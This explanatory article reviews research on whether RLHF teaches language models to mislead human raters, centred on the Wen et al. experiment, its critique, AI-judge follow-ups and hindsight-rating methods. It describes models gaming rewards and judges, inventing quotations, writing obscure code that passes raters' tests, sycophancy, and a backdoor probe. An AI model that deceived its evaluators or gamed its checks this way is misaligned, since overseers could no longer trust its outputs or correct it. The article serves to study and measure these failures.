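# Measuring whether AI manipulates human raters by comparing their ratings with independent ground truth

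## Raters, ground truth and what counts as manipulation

Developers depend on people's judgments of AI outputs to train and evaluate their systems. A rater is a person who gives such a judgment, and approval is the rater's verdict that an output is correct or good. Because raters can be wrong, training that rewards a system for approval may favour outputs that look right to raters but are not. Researchers test for this by comparing approval with ground truth, the correct verdict on an output, which they establish by a method the AI could not influence. For example, they might run a computer program through tests that the model never saw, or have several careful readers check an answer about a long text with no time limit.

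### How ratings train and rank AI systems

The standard way to train AI on human ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model, a system that generates text, to answer questions and follow instructions. They then ask people which of several answers to the same prompt is best, and use these preferences to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score for how much people would like it. In the last step, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use the reward model in this step because paying people to judge every answer would cost far too much.

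Developers now combine RLHF with other training methods. When a program can check an answer, as in mathematics or code, they often use the result of the check as the reward. Lambert describes this "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" as the newest part of the process. Human preferences still matter most for tone, style and everything else that a program can't check.

People's votes are also used to rank models. Arena, a website whose visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one, reported in June 2026 that it had collected more than 82 million votes. The following month, it published the results of using AI search agents to check over 2 million factual claims from the models' answers. It found only a weak positive correlation between how much people preferred a model and how factual it was. A long answer with many factual claims can win a vote even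 if some of those claims are wrong.

### Why approval can reward misleading the rater

The worry that AI might mislead its raters dates back to early work on learning from human preferences. OpenAI's 2017 description of the method included the example of a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The engineers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. The robot need not have intended to fool anyone. The raters' approval depended on the image, and making the image look right was easier than grasping the object.

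Lambert treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A reward model at best approximates what people want. As training continues, the scores it gives keep rising, but the actual quality of the answers rises and then falls. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that score well but are unhelpful.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the mechanism for one kind of misleading answer. Sycophancy is agreement with a user's view even when the view is false. In their idealised model of RLHF, training changes the probability of each answer like this:

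new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

Here β sets how strongly training favors high-reward answers, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The multiplier on an answer's probability grows exponentially with its reward. The change in how often the model agrees with false views equals the covariance, across the original model's answers, between agreeing and e^(β × reward), divided by Z. When β is small, sycophancy grows if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than answers that correct the user.

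Suppose, for illustration, that a model agrees with a user's mistake half the time, and that the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction. Agreement rises from 50% to 73% with β at 1, and to 88% with β at 2. If the original model agreed only 1% of the time, the same one-point difference would raise agreement to less than 3% with β at 1. This fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that the effect nearly vanishes where the original model has high confidence in its answer.

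Training on a given reward can amplify a bias toward agreeing with the user but cannot create one, so Shapira and colleagues look for its origin in the preference data. If raters favour answers that agree with the user, the reward model will too. Such a bias would be a fault in a proof checker, but in a reward model it reflects what raters liked. In Shapira and colleagues' computational experiments, gaps in reward were common, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried.

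Something similar happened with ChatGPT. OpenAI explained in May 2025 that an update the month before had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Lambert recalls that, as one result, the model applauded a user's claim to be both a god and a prophet. However, the clicks came from ordinary users, whom a company cannot instruct and train as it can its hired raters.

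### A hundred answers, before and after training

An invented example can define the quantities these experiments use. A model answers 100 questions, and raters judge each answer without knowing the ground truth. Developers then train the model for approval, it answers the same questions again, and raters judge the new answers. The model gets 50 right and 50 wrong both times.

| | Before training | After training |
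|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 50 | 50 |
| Right answers that raters approve | 35 | 45 |
| Wrong answers that raters approve | 15 | 30 |
| Approval (share of all answers approved) | 50% | 75% |
| Hit rate (share of right answers approved) | 70% | 90% |
| False positive rate (share of wrong answers approved) | 30% | 60% |
| Raters' accuracy (share of verdicts that are correct) | 70% | 65% |

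Accuracy here means the raters' accuracy. They are correct when they approve a right answer or reject a wrong one, which happens 35 + 35 = 70 times before training and 45 + 20 = 65 times after it. The model's answers are right 50% of the time before and after training.

A developer who sees only the approval row would conclude that the model had improved by half. With ground truth the developer can split that row into its parts:

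approval = (share of right answers × hit rate) + (share of wrong answers × false positive rate)

If correctness stays constant, approval can rise only if the hit rate or the false positive rate rises. In the table, both do. Ten of the 25 extra approvals go to right answers, which is an improvement because raters had been rejecting good work. The other 15 go to wrong answers. Anyone who relies on approved answers is worse off, because the share of those answers that are right falls from 70% to 60%.

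The overall gap between approval and correctness can also hide errors that cancel out. Before training, approval and correctness are both 50%, so the gap is zero, but raters still get 30 verdicts wrong because they reject 15 right answers and approve 15 wrong ones. Experiments such as the one in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) therefore report the false positive rate as well as approval and correctness. Even with the full table, it takes a further calculation to tell whether raters have become worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (their sensitivity) or just readier to approve any answer (their response bias).

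### Mistakes, persuasion and manipulation

After training, raters approve 30 wrong answers. In each case, the rater had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long article, and could have approved it for several quite different reasons.

The rater may have made an honest mistake by skipping a paragraph that plainly contradicts the answer. Nothing in the answer caused the rater to skip it, and most other raters would have noticed the contradiction.

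The rater may also have missed the error because it was hard to spot. For example, the answer might mix up two events that the article describes many pages apart, which few raters would notice in the time they have. Harder questions produce more errors like this. Better models may too, because once a model stops making obvious mistakes, the errors that remain are the ones raters tend to miss.

The rater may also have leaned towards rejecting the answer, then changed their mind after reading the argument for it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), calls this rational persuasion when it works through relevant facts and sound reasons, so that people change their minds only if the evidence survives their scrutiny. Rational persuasion can still lead a rater to the wrong conclusion, because honest evidence is sometimes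 misleading and three minutes leaves little time to check it.

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. An invented quotation from the article would qualify. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds that manipulation often works covertly, and that its most dangerous forms leave people unaware of how their judgment was shaped. Akbulut and colleagues count manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion, while *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes manipulation and persuasion as overlapping, but both use about the same test, which is whether the person could consciously weigh what influenced them.

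That line is harder to apply to a machine. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, found no consensus definition, and sorted the existing ones by how they treat four things:

- Incentive: whether influencing the person would raise the system's reward in training.
- Intent: whether it makes sense to understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective.
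- Covertness: how far the person is unaware of the attempt.
- Harm: on one account, whether the person would have been better off without it.

No single criterion is enough to define manipulation. A system may have an incentive to manipulate and never act on it. Making organ donation the default choice works through people's inertia, yet many would call it beneficial. Intent is the hardest criterion to apply, because researchers cannot easily determine a language model's goals or how it represents the world. Carroll and colleagues say they use the word "intent" without any claim about what goes on in a machine's mind. Some writers reserve "manipulation" for cases that involve something like planning, while others require only that training favoured an output because it drew undeserved approval. Much of the disagreement over experiments on raters comes from this difference in definition.

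### What a comparison with ground truth can detect

With ground truth, a researcher can count the wrong verdicts, see which way they err, and check whether they became more common after training. Comparing ratings from before and after training also helps account for honest mistakes. If the raters, time limit and questions stay the same, the raters should be about as careless the second time as the first, so carelessness alone would probably not double the false positive rate. It is more likely that the answers changed. They may contain subtler errors, better arguments or invented evidence, but a researcher can't tell which from the error rates alone.

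To separate these, researchers need other evidence. They can give raters more time, or compare wrong answers of similar difficulty from the model before and after training, to see how much of the rise comes from errors that are hard to spot. They can read the answers and look up the quotations. They can also tell raters afterwards how an answer was put together and see whether they still approve of it. Asking raters whether they felt manipulated is a poor substitute, as Carroll and colleagues point out, because people may misunderstand how the system works and being asked can lead them to say yes.

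To support a claim about what the system learned to do, researchers need evidence of which outputs earned reward during training and whether the behaviour changes when the reward does. Carroll and colleagues suggest a similar test for intent. If a system adapts its behaviour to keep its influence over a person when circumstances change, planning becomes a more plausible explanation than accident.

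Manipulation doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict. If a model supports a right answer with an invented quotation and the rater approves, the comparison with ground truth counts the rating as correct. Akbulut and colleagues allow for this by separating harm in the process, where someone's reasoning is undermined, from harm in the outcome. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, they counted the manipulative cues in a model's messages and separately measured changes in people's beliefs and behaviour. More frequent cues were not consistently associated with greater success in changing them. They called the second measure "persuasive efficacy" because people may have changed their minds in response to honest arguments, manipulative cues or both. The false positive rate needs the same caution, since raters may approve wrong answers for reasons other than manipulation.

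A fact-checker who goes through an answer sentence by sentence will miss paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are each true. The ground truth therefore also has to cover the conclusion the rater draws from the answer. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. The share of responses with a perfect score from evaluators rose to more than 80%, which the paper gives as a 48% increase. Paltering also became substantially more frequent on a benchmark called Marketplace, as did empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims.

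### The main views

Researchers disagree about how to interpret numbers like those in the table. Wen and colleagues treat a growing gap between approval and correctness as a measure of how much training has taught a model to mislead people. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that such a gap can come from faulty training or weak checking, where neither the model nor its judge had the information needed to get the answer right. Another view is that people rate advice too early and should wait until they know how it turned out. Optimists about debate expect truth to win because a false claim is harder to defend once someone attacks it. Sceptics think true and false claims are equally persuasive, in which case convincing a rater is not evidence that an answer is correct.

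## Whether a growing gap between approval and correctness shows manipulation

The best-known evidence that RLHF can teach a model to mislead its raters comes from an experiment by Wen and colleagues, presented at ICLR 2025. They trained models to win approval, had people judge outputs from before and after the training, and checked the judgments against ground truth. The outputs did not improve, but raters approved more of them, including many more wrong ones. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll do not dispute those ratings, but they argue that faults in the training would push almost any model towards bluffing, so the result reveals little about RLHF done properly.

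### How the experiment worked

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The true reward is whether an output is correct. The human reward is one person's judgment, made in limited time. The training reward is the automatic score that replaces that judgment during training.

The hypothesis is that a model will learn to exploit flaws in the automatic score, and that the same outputs will also fool people because people have similar flaws. The second part could easily fail, because the model has no contact with the raters during training and tricks that work on an automatic score often look absurd to a person. An earlier summarisation model, for example, earned high scores for summaries that people could barely read.

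Wen and colleagues used two tasks. The first came from QuALITY, a set of reading questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had established the right answers. Wen and colleagues kept two options per question, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it. The second task came from APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as right if it passed every test for its problem, an average of 34 tests.

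The models were Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. Both are small and, by now, old. Wen and colleagues first trained each one to imitate example answers, which gave them the "before" model, and then used reinforcement learning to produce the "after" model. They did this in three setups with different training rewards:

- Reading, general reward: a reward model trained on votes from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena.
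- Reading, task-specific reward: a reward model trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments from an earlier study of debate.
- Programming: a simple automatic check, since no large enough set of human ratings existed. In a pilot, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the model earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests for the problem.

The programming reward correlated with raters' verdicts almost as strongly (0.59) as one rater's verdicts did with another's (0.63). The correlation between raters' verdicts and ground truth was 0.49.

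Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task. After a practice round, they dropped those who were careless, cheated or agreed with whatever the model argued. That left 35 freelancers for reading, all native English speakers, and 10 students with Python experience for programming. The freelancers had three minutes per answer and could see the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts, did not know which model had written an answer, and never judged the same question twice.

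Wen and colleagues used 250 questions in each setup. On 200 of them, the models from before and after training were either both right or both wrong, in balanced numbers. Only one model got each of the other 50 right. They reweighted the overall figures to reflect the full set of questions. They calculated the false positive rate only from questions that both models got wrong, roughly 100 per setup, so a rise could not come from the trained model failing on different questions.

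In the reading task, this comparison is tightly controlled because each question has only two options, so two models that both answer wrong must have picked the same option. The question, the passage and the false conclusion are the same, and only the argument for that conclusion changes.

### What happened to approval and errors

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
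|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Raters who made more errors after training | 76% | 71% | 90% |
| p-value for the change in raters' errors | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

Correctness barely moved. With the general reward it fell by 1.8 points.

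These figures also allow a rough calculation of where the extra approvals went. Adding the approval rate to the error rate counts every approved wrong answer twice and every right answer once, so:

share of answers that are wrong but approved = (approval + error rate − correctness) ÷ 2

With the general reward, the share of answers that were wrong but approved rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) ÷ 2 = 9.3 points, while total approval rose by 9.4. Almost none of the increase came from raters recognising good answers that they had missed before. In programming, if correctness stayed exactly flat, wrong programs likewise received nearly all of the 14 extra approvals per 100 programs. If correctness also stayed flat with the task-specific reward, raters approved about 11 more wrong answers per 100 and about 5 fewer right ones.

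Raters in that last setup ended up with an error rate of 58.5%, worse than chance. They had not done well before training either. They had three minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, which takes most people about 15 minutes. Most of what they knew about an answer must have come from the model's argument for it and what they found by skimming. Many real users are in the same position, but the reading results are not a guide to what a careful reader with enough time would approve.

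### Checks on the raters and a control model

To check whether a few gullible raters could have produced the result, Wen and colleagues compared each rater's errors on the models before and after training (last two rows of the table). The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if training had made no difference. For programming, which had only ten raters, it is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The reading results provide much stronger evidence.

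Raters worked at least as hard on the trained model's output as on the other model's. They spent slightly longer on its programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. On the reading task they used the full three minutes for both models, so they did not give up early, but we can't tell whether they would have spent longer on the trained model's answers without the limit.

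The most informative check was a control model, for which Wen and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning but rewarded only correct answers or programs that passed every test. Raters judged its outputs on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the original rewards. Reinforcement learning alone did not produce the large increase, so the choice of reward must have mattered.

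In the reading half of this control, the true reward depended only on the chosen option, not on the argument. The arguments therefore did not improve, and raters often marked themselves unsure, which counts as not approving. The control model may have misled people less partly because it had never been trained to argue for any answer, right or wrong.

### What got past the raters

Wen and colleagues also read the outputs together with the raters' comments. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Its inventions were sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to the answer before training, and were more convincing afterwards. On a question about funding for open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong option with a long made-up quotation full of economic statistics. The rater agreed and gave the statistics as the reason.

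Other arguments used real quotes from the passage out of context or contained a subtle mistake about cause and effect. The trained model was also more consistent than the earlier model, which sometimes began by defending option A and ended by defending B, a mistake raters spotted easily.

Wrong programs from the trained model often passed all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote, while those from the earlier model typically failed the first one. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. On one problem, the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, and the rater could see the mistake in a short, clearly named function. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% but got a better rating. It consisted of nested loops that the rater couldn't follow, and it passed every test the rater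 tried.

The invented quotations count as manipulation under Akbulut and colleagues' definition, but a more consistent argument does not, and a messy program does not appear to. Wen and colleagues did not report how much each of these contributed to the rise in false positives.

### The case that faulty training caused it

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on the experiment. They reran the reading task with the original code and the general reward, and the automatic measures showed the same pattern, with training reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But they noticed that their trained models gave one letter in about 98% of answers. They also downloaded the "before" model that Wen and colleagues had released, and found that it chose B 88.5% of the time.

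They found that the code cut each story off after 482 tokens. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 can take in at most 4,096 tokens, but 482 is less than an eighth of that limit. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened version was still enough to answer each question. GPT-4o judged that it was not enough for about 86 to 88% of the questions.

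The reward model received even less information, only the question, the two options and the argument, with none of the story. The task-specific reward model had also been trained on human judgments with only these inputs. A reward model without the story can detect whether an argument is confident and coherent, but it has almost no way to detect whether the answer is right.

The model usually can't determine the answer, and it would gain little from a correct one because the judge can't recognise it. But it can guess and then argue for the guess, with invented quotations if necessary. Its accuracy on two-option questions was about 52% before training and 50% after, which looks like guessing. The finding that correctness did not improve is weak because the model had little chance to improve.

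Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then fixed the setup. They gave both models the whole story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama-3.1-8B, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. They also instructed the reward model to distrust any quotation that did not match the story word for word. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the training reward rose with it. They conclude that training would give a model little incentive to bluff when it can gain so much reward by being correct.

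They found milder problems in the programming setup. The code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They did not rerun this setup, and they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these problems explained most of the effect there.

Their evidence also has gaps. One further run kept the new model and the new instructions but withheld the story from the reward model and cut it short for the answering model, as the original code had done. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy disappeared even though the text was still missing. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the missing text entirely caused that pattern in the original. The newer model or the new instructions must have made a difference, and they did not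 test those separately. They reply that the original result looks fragile either way, since it would then depend on one old model or on the wording of a prompt. That is fair, but Wen and colleagues mainly claimed that approval rises without correctness, not that correctness falls, so a run in which the reward rose while accuracy stayed at chance would still fit that claim.

The rerun covered only one of the three setups and did not use human raters. Each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, which was a lot for an academic budget. The repaired run therefore gives an accuracy figure but no false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters approve, and either can change without the other. Suppose, for illustration, that raters had become as easy to fool as in the original experiment, with the false positive rate rising from 46.7% to 70.2%. Before training,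 51 of 100 answers would be wrong and raters would approve about 24 of them. After training, 28 would be wrong and raters would approve about 20. Raters would approve fewer errors in total, but the remaining errors would be much harder to catch. Nobody knows whether this happened, because nobody showed the repaired model's wrong answers to people.

### The reply on realism and intent

Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argue that cutting long inputs is realistic because popular training software commonly does it. The leading laboratories may have enough computing power to train on long texts, but many other companies do not. They withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to simulate real raters, who can't check a long article for every answer they judge. Earlier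 studies of debate had also used judges who could not read the text.

The second point is stronger than the first. Human raters do approve things they have not checked, and a reward model trained on their verdicts will learn to do the same. But Wen and colleagues' raters had three minutes with the passage, which gave them much more to go on than no passage at all. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll add that the judges in the debate studies had help, including a tool that verified quotations and, in some versions, an opponent who could attack a false claim. Without the passage or that help, a judge can only go by how convincing the argument sounds. The reply on truncation also doesn't explain why the code cut stories so far below the model's own limit.

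The dispute over intent depends on what "unintended" means. The 2025 paper stressed that earlier researchers had produced misleading models on purpose, by asking models to deceive people or by designing rewards that encouraged cheating, whereas in its own experiment the behaviour emerged from standard practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll think the missing text puts the experiment closer to the earlier work. Wen and colleagues respond that they never prompted the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or rewarded deception as such. They say the model learned to deceive human raters because the reward was flawed. They argue that if every exploitable reward made an experiment "intentional", training on ordinary human preferences would count too, but they accept that intent is a matter of degree.

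They also describe the work as a "model organism", meaning a system built to display a problem so that researchers can study it. A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that the paper had not presented the work that way, and that later papers had cited it as a case of misalignment arising naturally. The objection seems right. A model organism can show that something is possible and how it works, but not how often it happens in ordinary training, which is what many people took from the paper. The paper should also have mentioned that the story text was missing, whether because of a bug or by choice.

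### What survives the critique

Whatever went wrong in training, people approved many more wrong answers from the model trained for approval than from the other model, and they rated both in the same conditions without knowing which was which. So a model can learn from an automatic score to produce wrong answers that people it has never encountered will approve, and a developer who tracked approval would have seen only progress. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll themselves accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They note that such misleading behavior has already appeared in products trained on feedback from users rather than hired raters.

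The size of the effect can't be used as an estimate for ordinary RLHF, at least for reading tasks, because a company training a model to answer questions about documents would normally let the model read them.

The programming result is stronger. Most of the problem descriptions were complete, and the critics doubt that the faults explain it. Its own weakness is that the reward was not a model of human preferences. Training rewarded the model for passing two easy tests, and raters then judged its programs largely by writing a few easy tests, so it is not very surprising that the model did well with them. The setup is still realistic, because developers often reward code for passing whatever tests they have, and human reviewers often check the same obvious cases.

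The experiment shows manipulation under the broad definition, which considers only what training favoured, and the control model trained on correctness is good evidence for this. It offers no evidence of manipulation under the narrow definition, which requires something like planning. A model that has read a tenth of a story usually lacks the information to tell whether its answer is false, so its behaviour is closer to bluffing, or to the disregard for truth that *Machine Bullshit* studies, than to lying.

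Another result fits this reading. Wen and colleagues tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could pick out bad outputs. It scored 99.3%, where guessing would score 50%, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. On the approval-trained model, it did little better than guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that methods tested on deliberately trained deception may miss deception that emerges by accident. The probe may also have failed because the approval-trained model didn't recognise its mistakes and so wasn't being deceptive.

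### Newer tests with AI judges

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the experiment with a sound training setup and human raters. The closest studies use an AI judge instead of human raters. They can't show what people would approve, but they help with one part of the dispute because the AI judges have all the information they need.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model answer school maths problems, judge its own answers without a solution sheet, and train on the ones it accepted. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. The judge's false positive rate rose from 65% to 91%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and changed nothing else, this inflation did not occur.

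The judge in this experiment had enough information, and the same model got 93% of the problems right when it solved them itself. As a judge, though, it accepted answers that looked plausible. Telling it to recompute the solution hardly helped, with a false positive rate of 72%. Making it write down its own answer before assessing the other one reduced the rate to about 1%. A judge can evidently fail in this way even when it has the source material, which weakens the argument that the reward model's lack of access to that material was the whole problem.

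The evidence supports the other half of the critique more strongly. Zhou had deliberately kept the answering model from reasoning, to hold its accuracy low. When the model could reason, and got 76 to 88% of its answers right from the start, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only 9 to 13 points. The gap equals the wrong answers accepted minus the right answers rejected, so it can never be larger than the share of answers that are wrong, which leaves a model that is usually right little room to mislead. Chance also played a part. When Zhou repeated the training with a different model, Google's Gemma, acceptance rose without accuracy in three of five runs, and acceptance did not rise in the other two.

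Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, let the answering models write out their working. The larger of the two models started at 61% accuracy, and rewarding it for correct answers added 5.4 points, so it had room to improve. Rewarding the models for convincing a judge did not detectably improve accuracy in any of the 12 pairings of model and judge, but the judge accepted more answers in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded acceptance. Rewarding the smaller model for correct answers produced no clear gain either, so its flat accuracy can't be attributed to the judges.

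Better judges accepted fewer wrong answers. By the end of training, the strongest judge accepted about half of them, and the others accepted between 76 and 99%. Accuracy stayed flat under the strongest judge but fell from 33% to 2% under one of the weakest. One answer that the strongest judge accepted was sound until its last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

So a model that could have become more accurate sometimes became more convincing instead, even though the judge could see the full problem. This counts against the expectation that the effect vanishes once the missing text is restored. However, the gain available from being right was about 5 points in Wang's experiment and 23 in the repaired reading task. A plausible explanation for both results is that models learn whichever is easier, being right or looking right, and that which is easier varies by task. If so,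 whether RLHF teaches models to mislead also depends on the task, and it would be useful to find out in which tasks it does.

### The experiment that would decide it

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's dispute with Wen and colleagues is unusually easy to settle in principle, because the raters' interface and the ground truth already exist. Settling it would still require a training run that both sides would accept as ordinary, followed by human ratings.

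The run would use a current model that can read whole stories. To find out which fault mattered, researchers would separately vary whether the model sees the full story and whether the reward model does, which gives four trained models. A fifth, trained on correctness, would be the control, preferably with some reward for clear arguments so that it isn't at a disadvantage in style. The quotation check needs its own comparison because it blocks one of the main ways the original model fooled people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll included it in their repair, so their pipeline is safer than one that only restores the text.

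Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), including Fluri, make the general case for controls like these in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*. They argue that studies of humanlike failures in AI, such as deception, often leave simpler explanations untested. One example is the claim that models resist shutdown to preserve themselves. Much of that resistance later turned out to come from ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task. Gupta and colleagues also rescored the same outputs with different judges and cut-offs, and the rate of misaligned behaviour ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. An experiment with one model, one prompt and one reward can't rule out that its result depends on small choices like these.

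Human raters would then judge answers from every model without knowing their source. The main measure is again the false positive rate on questions that all the compared models got wrong, but researchers now also need to match the wrong answers by how hard they are to check. For answers about a story, separate readers with no time limit could find the sentences that refute each answer and note how far apart they are. For programs, researchers could match the share of tests each one fails, because a program that breaks on one rare input is naturally harder to catch than one that breaks on most inputs.

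Researchers have to match answers on the error itself, not on how it is presented. If training teaches a model to write tangled code, that change is part of what they want to measure, and comparing tangled programs only with other tangled programs would hide it. Having raters judge some wrong answers with the arguments or invented quotations removed would help to show what persuades them.

If the false positive rate rises only where the story text is missing, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll are right about the reading task. If it also rises in the fully repaired setup, even while accuracy improves, ordinary training makes errors more convincing, and Wen and colleagues were right about this broader claim, although their own experiment could not establish it.

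Testing better models takes more questions, because they make fewer errors both before and after training. If accuracy is 49% before training and 72% after, and the errors are independent, both models would be wrong on only about 14% of questions. Researchers would then need around 700 questions to collect the 100 shared errors that Wen and colleagues had in each setup.

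## Whether ratings given after the outcome is known are a better test

A rater with enough time can check an answer about a story against the story, but someone who asks a chatbot which television to buy can't tell whether the advice was good until they find out what the television is like. Users usually rate a chatbot before then, at the end of the conversation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on such ratings encourages AI to mislead people, and that raters should learn how the advice turned out before they judge it. The main objection, which comes from psychology, is that people who know how a decision turned out tend to judge it by its result, even when the result was due to luck, and to think that they could have seen the result coming.

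### A forecast that the AI can influence

An immediate rating, given straight after the interaction, depends partly on how the customer expects things to turn out. A customer who gives shopping advice five stars expects to be happy with the purchase, largely because of what the chatbot told them. A chatbot can therefore get higher ratings by making customers more optimistic. A hindsight rating, given once the customer knows the outcome, is based on what actually happened, which the chatbot can no longer exaggerate.

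Liang and colleagues express the difference as two quantities:

foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) × U(s)

Each s is a possible state of the world, such as the television having an 8K screen or not, and the sums run over all such states. U(s) is the benefit the user can expect in state s, given what they do after the conversation. The user assigns probability b(s) to that state after talking to the AI. The probability w(s) comes from a model of the world that was not given the conversation.

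Suppose a television is worth 1 to the customer if it has an 8K screen and −1 if it doesn't. The real chance that it has one is 10%, but the chatbot has left the customer 90% sure that it does. The foresight value of buying it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the hindsight value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The chatbot could raise the foresight value further by sounding more certain, but it could raise the hindsight value only by steering the customer to a better television or away from buying one.

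How long the rater waits also matters. Liang and colleagues prove that if each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before, a comparison of two AI systems after N steps can differ from the true comparison by at most:

γ^(N+1) × (largest benefit per step − smallest benefit per step) ÷ (1 − γ)

When γ is 0.9, the limit is 9 times the range of benefits if people rate immediately, about 3 times if they rate after 10 steps, and about 0.05 times if they rate after 50. To apply this to ratings, they assume that people correctly judge what they have seen, apart from random noise, an assumption the psychologists dispute.

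Waiting for real outcomes would make training very slow, so Liang and colleagues simulate them in a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). A large language model plays a customer who talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. The model then simulates what the customer would find out about the purchase, and judges the chatbot with that knowledge.

True utility is −1 if the customer buys a product without the feature they need, 0 if they buy nothing, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. After training on immediate ratings, a small chatbot based on Llama-2-7B got an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. Training on hindsight ratings gave a rating of 0.41 and a true utility of 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes less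 accurately. This supports the claim that the simulation need not be very accurate as long as the chatbot's sales talk can't affect it.

This setup avoids one fault in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, where the model was usually given too little of the story to determine the right answer. Liang and colleagues' chatbot had the full list of product features in its prompt, so it could have answered truthfully. The customer lacked this information, as people who ask for advice usually do.

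### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues then tested two finished chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Both used Llama-3-8B and had been trained with simulated customers, one on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight ratings. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used the first chatbot and ten used the second.

Participants saw a list of products with their features hidden, and a requirement such as an 8K screen. They could ask the chatbot about that feature or the price, and read its pre-generated answers. They then bought something or left, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Next, buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, while non-buyers learned nothing new. Everyone then rated the service again. Buyers also chose whether to keep the product or return it, and Liang and colleagues counted a return as regret.

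| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Change | −1.09 | +0.02 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The difference between the two changes is 0.02 − (−1.09) = 1.11 points. Comparing changes removes any effect that shifts both groups equally, such as a tendency to answer more strictly the second time.

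A company that saw only the immediate ratings could not have told the chatbots apart. The worse chatbot was rated 0.05 points higher, but the margin of error on that gap is about 0.28 points, since individual ratings varied by about a point either way and there were 100 people per chatbot.

The utility scores also imply that about half the people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings bought a product that lacked what they needed, which scores −1. Every score is −1, 0 or a positive number no greater than 1, so this group's average of −0.16 and standard deviation of 0.87 are possible only if about half its scores are −1. The same calculation gives between 6 and 15% for the other chatbot.

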